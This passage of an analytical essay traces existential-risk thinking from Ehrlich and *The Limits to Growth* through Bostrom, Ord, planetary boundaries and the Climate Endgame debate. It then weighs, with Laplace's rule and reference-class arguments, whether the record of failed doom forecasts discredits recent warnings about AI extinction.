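This argument doesn't show, however, that any such disaster is coming. It also makes people depend on foresight, and Ehrlich's foresight failed. He too wanted governments to act before the disaster and to accept the moral costs, and officials sterilised people by force to prevent famines that would not have happened anyway. Bostrom also noted that a correct forecast may achieve nothing. People had predicted the nuclear arms race, and it still happened.

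Trial and error fails only for the final catastrophe, and people can still learn from smaller accidents that may come before it. In one of Bostrom's examples, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom feared that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier, but the accident also alerted scientists to a danger they had not foreseen.

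In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom turned the argument against innovation in general. *Nick Bostrom an introduction* summarises his claim that innovation, which proceeds largely by trial and error, creates increasingly catastrophic risks. Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. The comparison is vivid but hard to test, because no run of white balls proves that the urn contains no black one.

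### Technology as the danger

Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* underestimated what people would invent. The founders of existential-risk studies expected a great deal of invention and feared some of it. Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first, because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. On this view, underestimating technology also means underestimating the danger.

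Ord added that the new threats resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change. They would come from a sudden breakthrough and the acts of a few people, whereas climate change builds up slowly from everyone's small choices. Shortages of food and metals also build up slowly, and rising prices give people a reason to respond before supplies run out, but there is no similar price signal before a new virus appears.

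This is the founders' best answer to the Malthusian failure, because it identifies the assumption that misled Ehrlich and avoids it. But a forecaster can also overestimate inventors. Nobody has built Eric Drexler's assemblers, the machines behind the danger that Bostrom ranked first in 2002. Ehrlich also underestimated the people trying to prevent the disaster, and a writer on engineered viruses could repeat his mistake by imagining much better weapons but only slightly better vaccines.

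### A sustainable path

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposed aiming for "a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state", and compared humanity with a rocket to make the point. *The Limits to Growth* had recommended levelling off population and industrial capital. Bostrom would have counted this as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ended technological progress. But the book's MIT team expected science, education and the arts to keep growing in their steady state, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

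In *The Precipice*, Ord applied the idea of sustainability to risk, calling one in six per century an "unsustainable level of risk". At that rate, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. For an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to cut the risk to about one in 14,000 per century. Ord concluded that people must either bring the risk down or destroy themselves, probably within a few centuries.

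Ord's argument has the same form as the main claim of *The Limits to Growth*. In both, a trend leads to ruin if it continues, but people can choose to change it, and if they do, the forecast no longer applies. The MIT team at least published the model behind their trend, while Ord's trend rests on his own estimates of the risk in two centuries. His conclusion follows from those estimates, but a reader who puts this century's risk at one in 1,000 has no reason to accept it.

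Bostrom's idea of a sustainable trajectory is also difficult to apply. A government could defend a new coal-fired power station as a stage on the way to lasting safety, and only a forecast of later technology could show whether it was right. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises a further problem for maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people should above all avoid existential catastrophe. Maxipok would be enough if likely futures divided sharply into the extremely good and the rest. But a safe trajectory could still lead to a disappointing future, and the paper argues that many actions can improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk.

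### From too many people to too few

By 2022 some longtermists feared that the population would shrink. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, devoted a chapter to the danger of stagnation. He compared humanity to a climber without ropes on a sheer cliff, who would eventually tire if he stayed still and could be safe only by reaching the top. He worried that falling birth rates would leave too few researchers to keep technology advancing.

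The economist Charles Jones worked out this effect in a paper published the same year. Suppose that each generation is four-fifths as large as the one before, roughly what happens if women have 1.6 children on average, and that the same share of people do research. Counting the present generation as one, all the research that people would ever do comes to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

generations' worth at the present rate. New ideas would dwindle along with the people, and living standards would stop rising. A population of 10 billion would fall below 2 billion within eight generations. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that people should try to stabilise the population instead of letting it shrink like this.

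Ord had anticipated part of this. He thought nearly everyone would agree that a world of fewer than a billion people was underpopulated. But he also recorded that the United Nations, which in 2004 thought a falling world population likely, thought it less probable by 2011. The UN now expects the population to peak around 2080. Ehrlich went wrong projecting food supplies over about two decades, whereas the calculation above projects birth rates over more than two centuries. Spears and Geruso can reply that countries whose birth rates have fallen well below two children per woman have so far not raised them again permanently. But a forecaster sixty years ago could have found similar support for endless growth.

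MacAskill's fear of stagnation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that new technology is the main danger. If inventions create most of the risk, fewer inventors should make the world safer. He can answer that nuclear weapons already exist, and that technology might stall after people learn to engineer deadly viruses but before they learn to stop them. If the risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, the chance of surviving three centuries in that position would be (5/6)³, or 58 per cent. But if technology stalled before anyone could build the most dangerous weapons, stagnation might prevent more deaths than it caused. The argument therefore depends on the order in which inventions would arrive, which nobody knows.

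A shrinking population at least gives people decades to respond, so by Bostrom's own test they can tackle it by trial and error. Some of these trials have been cruel. In 1966 Romania's government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and by 1989 about 10,000 women had died, mostly from unsafe abortions. Unlike Ehrlich, Spears and Geruso reject coercion.

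## 2014–2026: The return of ecological limits to the field

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord thought that people could survive most ecological disasters and learn from them. From 2014, some other researchers in the field began to doubt this. They asked how much environmental damage modern societies could absorb, and what would happen if another disaster struck an already damaged world. Unlike Paul Ehrlich, they seldom predicted when famines would occur.

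### Planetary boundaries and human thresholds

In 2009 a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed nine planetary boundaries, or limits on how far people can safely change the Earth. They cover climate change, ozone loss, fertiliser pollution and six other processes. According to *Planetary Boundaries*, by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, staying within the limits gives humanity a good chance of keeping the Earth in the kind of stable state in which civilisation developed. In his 2014 essay *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, placed this research in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*.

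That year Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined the boundaries with the study of catastrophic risk in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014). They argued that both groups of researchers were vague about harm to people. Earth scientists said that crossing a threshold would be unacceptable to humanity, but they set thresholds only for nature. Risk researchers worried about large losses of human well-being without specifying how large. Baum and Handoh therefore added a threshold for the human system and defined a global catastrophe as crossing it. The definition depends on resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and stay in roughly the same condition. A shock that exceeds a society's resilience might leave far fewer people with much less technology, or nobody at all.

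Baum and Handoh also changed how planetary boundaries deal with uncertainty. Earth scientists had set a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, partly to avoid the collapse of ice sheets. But nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide an ice sheet can withstand, so keeping to 350 only makes a collapse unlikely. They wanted governments to choose an acceptable probability of collapse first and calculate the limit from it, much as Adrian Kent had started from an acceptable risk when he judged particle colliders. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of losing an ice sheet is 5 per cent at 350 parts per million and 20 per cent at 420, slightly below the present level. A government that accepts a 5 per cent chance would aim for 350, and one that accepts 20 per cent could stop at 420.

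In their main example, the human and environmental thresholds are far apart. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into rivers and seas, where it lowers the oxygen that fish need. In the worst case, most life in the oceans would die. Baum considered this a major environmental harm, but thought civilisation might manage without seafood and that the disaster probably couldn't happen for thousands of years. So crossing a planetary boundary doesn't necessarily mean that civilisation is in danger. Nobody has worked out where the human threshold is, and Beard and Torres call the framework underdeveloped and only informally applied.

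### From single hazards to vulnerability

Other researchers asked how local damage could become global. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge divided a catastrophe into three parts: a vital system that fails, a way for the failure to spread round the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit it. In this scheme, a famine in one region threatens humanity only if something spreads it, such as smoke from a nuclear war dimming the sun everywhere.

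In *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, Baum (2018) pointed out that world trade lets other countries help one whose harvest has failed, but that one breakdown can disrupt a whole supply chain when companies keep little in stock. He criticized the field for putting most of its effort into preventing catastrophes and neglecting to prepare for them. Existing food stocks would feed the world for only four to seven months, while a nuclear winter could last for years. People could also eat crops now fed to animals, which in normal times would supply enough calories for four billion people.

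Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner, brought overpopulation back into the field. She complained that researchers preferred "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and artificial intelligence, which strike suddenly and belong to a clear area of expertise. She wanted them to also study "unsexy" risks, including soil erosion, overfishing, water shortage and overpopulation, which build up slowly, span many disciplines, and result from ordinary people having children and earning a living.

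Kuhlemann's account weakens Bostrom's argument that people can manage ecological dangers by trial and error. People who grow up with depleted fisheries may think they are normal, and so never notice an error to learn from. Kuhlemann also rejected the ethics behind the founders' rankings of risks, and counted only the harm to people alive at the time of a disaster. On that view, ecological decline would deserve study even if it could never cause extinction. But adopting that view doesn't make overpopulation more likely to cause a catastrophe.

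### What "Climate Endgame" proposed to study

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) asked whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct. Five of its eleven authors had helped propose the planetary boundaries in 2009. Luke Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Goodwin Gibbins at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper therefore directly connected researchers in existential-risk studies with earth scientists.

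Kemp and colleagues proposed research on four questions: whether warming could drive mass extinctions, how it could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, how far it could set off wars, political breakdown and financial crises, and how to combine the answers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They also called for a special report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

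"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, defined global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's people within years or decades, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Kemp and his colleagues thought the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for this work because it depends on what people value. They counted warming of 3°C or more by 2100 as extreme and admitted that their death thresholds were partly arbitrary.

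"Climate Endgame" (2022) has better evidence about warming than about collapse. It gives a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100 on the trends of the time, and cites the IPCC's estimate of an 18 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 4.5°C. If emissions and population both grew fast, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

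They also cited a study of the four largest maize exporters, but described these countries as the largest producers. The chance that all four would lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year was 7 per cent with 2°C of warming and 86 per cent with 4°C. The study didn't allow for farmers switching to more heat-tolerant varieties. Ehrlich, too, had made his forecast before anyone knew what effect new crops would have.

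None of these figures is a probability of collapse. Kemp and colleagues based their argument that collapse is possible partly on history, since changes in climate contributed to the fall of some earlier societies. They warned that premodern cases need careful handling. Baum notes, for example, that researchers still dispute how far drought contributed to the fall of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia about 4,200 years ago. The empire also had no modern science or worldwide trade.

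Kemp and colleagues also argued that several crises might strike together, and that warming might leave people unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Bostrom had made much the same point about resource depletion in 2002.

### The published objections

In October 2022 Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic warming but denied that the subject was neglected. Two scenarios with very high emissions, which many researchers now consider implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. The projection of two billion people in extreme heat also assumed heavy coal use and no climate policy. In a future that Burgess and colleagues found more plausible, warming would very likely reach 2.1 to 3.5°C and cost about 2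 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, they expected income per person to more than double in most countries.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that mentions of high-emission scenarios are a poor measure of research on catastrophe. They were right, because a scientist can use such a scenario to estimate wheat yields without asking whether hunger might lead to war. In *Climate Endgame* they had cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a section on extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

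Burgess and colleagues' own preferred range also reaches 3.5°C, which Kemp and colleagues would call extreme. Economists mostly estimate the cost of warming from past changes in weather, so their figures can't include a chain of crises that has never happened, though this doesn't show that such a chain is likely. Burgess and colleagues' objection to the coal-heavy scenario is stronger, because that scenario makes the heat projection look more probable than it is.

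They also compared warnings of climate catastrophe with the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s. They wrote that these forecasts had contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, which may have led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. The comparison supports caution about remedies, but it isn't evidence about the climate. Kemp and colleagues had proposed that citizens deliberate about how to respond, and defended that proposal again in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*.

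Roger Pielke also objected, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, that Kemp and colleagues wanted scientists to emphasise catastrophe to motivate political action. They had indeed written that knowledge of the worst cases can compel action, as the idea of nuclear winter did in 1983. The precedent is awkward for them because later models of nuclear winter gave milder results.

The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman called Kemp and colleagues' use of planetary boundaries and tipping points "uncritical". A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which a large change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, keeps itself going. *Reply to Kelman* defended the research behind both ideas. Kemp and colleagues conceded more to J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig, two legal scholars who questioned whether the IPCC was the right body to produce the special report they had proposed. They agreed that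 the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus makes it cautious, but thought that few other bodies had as much credibility. The IPCC hasn't adopted their proposal, and the only special report it planned for its current cycle is about cities.

### Checking World3 against the data

*The Limits to Growth* also attracted new attention. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, had compared its model, World3, with real data several times from 2008 and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison for ten variables: population, births, deaths, industrial output, food, services, non-renewable resources, pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, she explained that she had used four runs of the 2004 version of World3.

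| Run | Main assumption | Outcome | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | People behave as before | Collapse, mainly from resource shortage | In between |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse, mainly from pollution | Joint closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Very rapid technical progress | Growth stops, then a moderate decline | Joint closest |
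| Stabilised world | New technology and deliberate limits on growth | The smallest decline | Furthest |

Herrington acknowledged in her article for the Club of Rome that she couldn't tell the two closest runs apart, because for several variables they diverge significantly only after 2020. Only one of them ends in collapse, so her comparison can't show whether collapse is coming. It is some evidence against the standard run, in which resources become scarce soonest.

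A simpler model shows why fitting the past proves so little. Suppose that output starts at 1 and grows by about 3 per cent a year, but slows as it approaches a fixed limit. With r for the initial growth rate and K for the limit, output after t years is

output = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

| Limit on output | After 50 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 90 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 62 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 48 |

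After 50 years the three results differ by less than 4 per cent, which errors in world statistics could easily hide. After 150 years the largest is nearly twice the smallest. Data from the years of growth are therefore of very little use for estimating the limit. They are even less use for predicting whether output will level off or collapse, because in World3 the outcome depends on delayed effects that have hardly begun.

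The most important quantities are also the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues noted in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that the model's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against available data. Herrington had to use stand-ins for pollution, such as carbon dioxide and plastic.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted 35 of the World3 model's settings to match eight sets of real data as closely as possible. The largest changes were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how long pollution takes to do harm, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry. The recalibrated model still collapses in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

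The collapse still occurs in Nebel and colleagues' recalibrated model, so it doesn't depend on the exact settings of 1972. But they kept the model's structure, including the feedback loops that cause the collapse, and fitted it to years in which those loops had little effect. With so many settings to adjust, quite different combinations might fit the past about equally well and lead to different futures.

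According to an article on the website Resilience, industrial output in the model's standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. World manufacturing was still growing in 2025, though a delay of a few years would be consistent with the recalibration. Population will be a clearer test, since the United Nations expects it to keep growing well beyond the 2030s. But the model can't be tested if researchers recalibrate it whenever a predicted peak doesn't occur.

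### Whether ecological collapse could be existential

Many researchers accept that ecological damage could be terrible but see no likely way for it to cause extinction. Estimates of the smallest population likely to survive for many generations support this view. They range from 150 to 40,000 people, according to Baum. Even if the highest estimate is right, a disaster would have to kill all but one in 200,000 of the world's eight billion people, or leave the survivors too scattered to have children together. Failing harvests would probably do neither, because some regions would suffer less than others and a smaller population would need less food.

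Ord reached a similar conclusion about familiar environmental dangers in *The Precipice*, as did Wagner in 2026 about ecological collapse. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change to accompany William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, put the existential risk from warming at roughly one in 100,000. He argued that mammals had survived much hotter climates and that improvements in farming should outweigh the harm from warming. The argument about mammals is relevant to extinction but not to the survival of civilisation, because there were no cities or farms then.

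A permanent collapse is harder to rule out. In 2018 Baum and colleagues examined Derek Parfit's assumption that the survivors of a catastrophe would recover, and found that it lacked empirical support. Past recoveries are a poor guide. Egypt had a strong central government again less than two centuries after the Old Kingdom fell, but its people still had the Nile and the same simple farming methods. After a worldwide collapse, survivors might face a damaged climate, exhausted soils and no unaffected countries to help them.

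Still, a lack of evidence that people would recover doesn't show that they wouldn't. Sceptics have a strong case that ecological collapse wouldn't kill everyone, but a weaker case that it couldn't permanently ruin humanity's prospects, especially in combination with a war or an engineered pandemic. Researchers who estimate the risk of one hazard at a time can easily miss such combinations.

### The ecological strand in 2026

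Recent work has concentrated on how global risks combine. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often study nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI in isolation, although all arise within one connected global system. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp draws on the histories of more than 400 societies and argues that inequality and the greed of ruling groups made many of them fragile. He thinks ordinary people were often better off after earlier collapses, but that a global collapse would be far worse because most people now depend on industrial farming and several governments have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* reports that people have now crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

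This research makes up a substantial part of the field's published work. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a database for publications that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. The yearly total grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most common topic, followed closely by climate change. A separate group of papers on resilience and food supply began to appear in 2015, though a few authors wrote most of them.

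Counting papers probably overstates the influence of ecological research. Many of the publications counted mention catastrophic risk only in passing, and the data end in July 2024, so they miss the later surge of public concern about AI. Jehn and colleagues found that the most prominent works on catastrophic risk were still Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI, had more citations than any of them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the field's largest donors, has programmes for AI and pandemics but none for ecological collapse.

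Baum and Handoh's attempt to bring the two literatures together has had limited success. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, combines them in four scenarios, including "Stable Earth" and "Global Collapse". But *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* reports that researchers who study planetary boundaries and those who study catastrophic risk still tend not to engage with each other's work.

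## 2023–2026: What the record of failed doom forecasts shows about AI warnings

The researchers who brought ecological limits back into existential-risk studies seldom gave dates for disaster. Some people who warn about AI do, and since 2023 critics have answered them by listing earlier doomsday predictions whose dates passed without disaster. Many of these lists include Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famines that never came. The critics tend to conflate three arguments: that warnings of doom nearly always fail, so this one probably will too; that modern societies produce such warnings whatever the facts are; and that the people who issue the warnings have something to gain.

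### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky side by side

In *Time* on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI, under anything like present conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen", in a passage quoted in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*.

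Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) appeared the same week. It opens with "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", a line of Ehrlich's that a reader might take for Yudkowsky's. The article presents both men as fatalists with intelligent followers, and blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. It then quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before a prophet concludes that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong".

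Brand's question is fair, but it is harder to put to Yudkowsky than to Ehrlich. Ehrlich predicted that famine would come in the 1970s whatever anyone did, so the end of the decade showed whether he was right. Yudkowsky predicted what would happen if someone built a superhuman AI. Only such an AI that left people alive would refute that, however many years pass. This makes his claim less like Ehrlich's than the article suggests, and harder to correct. His bet with Bryan Caplan has a 2030 deadline, but losing it would cost him a little money and wouldn't oblige him to change his mind.

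The charge of fatalism fits Yudkowsky badly, because he called for action even though he thought success very unlikely. He wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres from the air, proposals the article itself criticises.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the mathematics behind China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist who had met European modellers working in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*. Her finding complicates the critics' account, which traces the policy to Ehrlich. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panic Mongers Have Pivoted to AI*, which compares Ehrlich with the technology critic Tristan Harris, gives the same account.

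In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023) objected that the statement left out AI's benefits and used two analogies certain to frighten people.

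In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis added more failed forecasts to the list. He called AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples run from a magazine's 1964 announcement that an age of famine had begun to a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis counted the pandemic forecast as a failure because he put Covid-19's death toll at 7 million, but that figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer to the truth than Lewis thought.

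Ehrlich's death in March 2026 revived the comparison. In Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, James Pethokoukis asked readers to imagine Yudkowsky chatting on *The Tonight Show* once or twice a year for a decade, to an audience of 10 or 15 million. Pethokoukis, an advocate of AI, thought he would sleep less easily if that happened. His worry was about influence, and Ehrlich's influence on television is not evidence of whether Yudkowsky is right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published the following month, placed AI last in a series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concluded that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply.

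### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, posted on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused the companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. The post had more than 25 million views within days, according to Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. The next evening Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

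Within three days, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) had printed Coxon's warning above one by Greta Thunberg from 2018 and one by Ehrlich from 1970. The three warnings make different kinds of claim, and only Ehrlich's has clearly failed. He predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years. Coxon said that something could happen. The warning attributed to Thunberg was that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, which sets a deadline for acting but not for extinction.

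A week later, the political scientist John Mueller cited older forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026). He quoted a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He also quoted H. G. Wells, who thought in the 1940s that the end of all life was near, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Mueller thought today's alarmists were more cunning than Morgenthau, because those who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction can claim to have been "90 percent right" if people are still here in ten years.

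He has a point. Suppose that a reader thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent equally likely to be correct. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should raise the sceptic's share only from 50 per cent to

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

Ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent risk. The same is true of any honest statement of a 10 per cent risk, including a surgeon's, so it is no sign that he chose the figure to avoid being proved wrong.

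Later that month, Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) made the comparison mainly in its title. Lind argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with AI, because it is a tool with many separate uses and "There is no 'one' AI". This argument about regulation does not depend on whether earlier prophecies came true.

### Putting a number on the record

None of these critics worked out what the record of failure implies. A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century gives one answer. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

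(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If people have issued 20 warnings of doom and all 20 have failed, the chance that the next one is true is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

The rule rests on two assumptions. One is that before the first trial, every possible success rate p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The other is that the trials are alike and independent. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Averaging p over all possible rates, with each weighted by that chance, gives

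∫p(1 − p)²⁰dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)²⁰dp = (1/462) ÷ (1/21) = 1/22

This 1/22 chance of extinction is higher than the critics wanted. It exceeds the 3 per cent that AI experts gave for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and is about twelve times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. With 8.3 billion people alive, it amounts to some 380 million expected deaths. A critic using this method would need about 260 failed warnings and no true ones to reach the superforecasters' figure. A run of 20 failures also does not rule out Hubinger's estimate. If one such warning in ten were true, 20 in a row would still fail about 12 per cent of the time.

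People who are worried about AI shouldn't rely on 1/22 either, because much of it comes from the starting assumption. With no trials, the rule gives a chance of one in two. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 2.4 per cent after the same 20 failures. Someone who initially thought the end of the world very unlikely would get a much lower figure, and 20 more failures would barely change it.

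The second assumption also fails. Defant's *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (2026) includes both William and Paul Paddock's *Famine—1975!* (1967) and *The Population Bomb*. But the Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted the same disaster for roughly the same years, so improved harvests proved them all wrong at once. Most of Mueller's quotations likewise concern a single danger, another world war. If 20 warnings concern only five separate dangers, the rule gives 1/7.

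### Which warnings belong on the list

Statisticians call the set of past cases behind such an estimate a reference class, and the estimate depends heavily on which one people choose. The counts in this table are invented, except in the last row, which uses the 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of doom, counted singly | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
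| The same warnings, grouped by danger | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Every prophecy of the end, including religious ones | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Warnings of death on a vast scale | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| Centuries of human existence | 2,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

No single row is the correct one. The thousand prophecies supply plenty of data, but a preacher calculating the date of the Second Coming from scripture has little in common with an engineer worried about a machine. The 2,000 centuries are useful for estimating the risk from asteroids, but much less so for AI, which existed only in the last of them. Narrower classes fit better but contain so few cases that the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption.

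In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, criticized the use of past false alarms to dismiss AI warnings. He was replying to an online argument that fears about AI were wrong because people had once wrongly feared coffee. Alexander pointed out that people have also worried too little, ignoring the dangers of tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin until many had been harmed. He argued that past panics can't serve as a rule of thumb until someone shows that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he thought nobody had. In a footnote, he added that even the coffee example was wrong, because kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did.

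His best point is that critics can select only the warnings that failed. If 30 out of 100 past warnings came true, a critic can still pick 20 of the other 70 and present an unbroken record of failure. If the critic had drawn 20 at random, the chance that none had come true would be less than one in a thousand. A list with no successes is therefore better evidence of how whoever compiled it chose the examples than of how often warnings fail.

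Alexander also found the same fault on his own side. He had liked the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, which everybody knew already, but it doesn't make superintelligent machines any more likely.

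But Alexander went too far when he wrote that the coffee example "proves literally nothing" and treated the longer lists in much the same way. A fair survey of all past warnings would be useful. He also helped his own case by counting the Black Death among the mass deaths that people had foretold, though it is hard to think who foretold it. The Second World War is a better example. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes how, after 1918, nearly every commentator in the West feared another war with more powerful weapons, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. Civilisation survived that war, as Mueller says, but the war killed tens of millions of people.

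### Warnings that people acted on

In *A Skeptic's Response to Marc Defant's Call for Us to Be Skeptical*, Robert Bernstein (2026) complained that Defant had cherry-picked his examples. Defant had included the 1970s fear of global cooling, for instance, although scientific papers predicting warming outnumbered those predicting cooling by more than six to one. Bernstein also objected that someone who pulls a fire alarm isn't predicting that the building will burn down.

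Hans Jonas had defended prophecies of doom in much the same way, and the defence is sound where people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out in 1987, and the layer is recovering. A critic who counted this warning as a failed forecast would be mistaken, because governments averted the disaster by acting on it.

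Mueller may have done something like that with poison gas. In 1924 Winston Churchill warned of what chemical weapons would do in a future war, and less than a year later governments signed the Geneva Protocol against their use. Armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the treaty did, but in either case people held back because they took the danger seriously. Mueller himself quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint is why some disasters didn't happen, the warnings about them weren't mistaken.

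Bernstein's defence doesn't cover Ehrlich or the Paddocks, who thought that nothing could prevent mass starvation. A claim like theirs is a prediction of disaster rather than a warning meant to help people avert it.

If people prevented five of the 20 predicted disasters, it is fairest to leave those five out, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. That leaves 15 failures, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/17 chance, or about 6 per cent, that the next warning comes true if nobody acts on it.

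### What survivors can never have seen

*Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* notes that the Doomsday Clock has not reached midnight since 1947. This could hardly have turned out otherwise, because a committee sets the hands, and if midnight had come as human extinction, nobody would have survived to report it.

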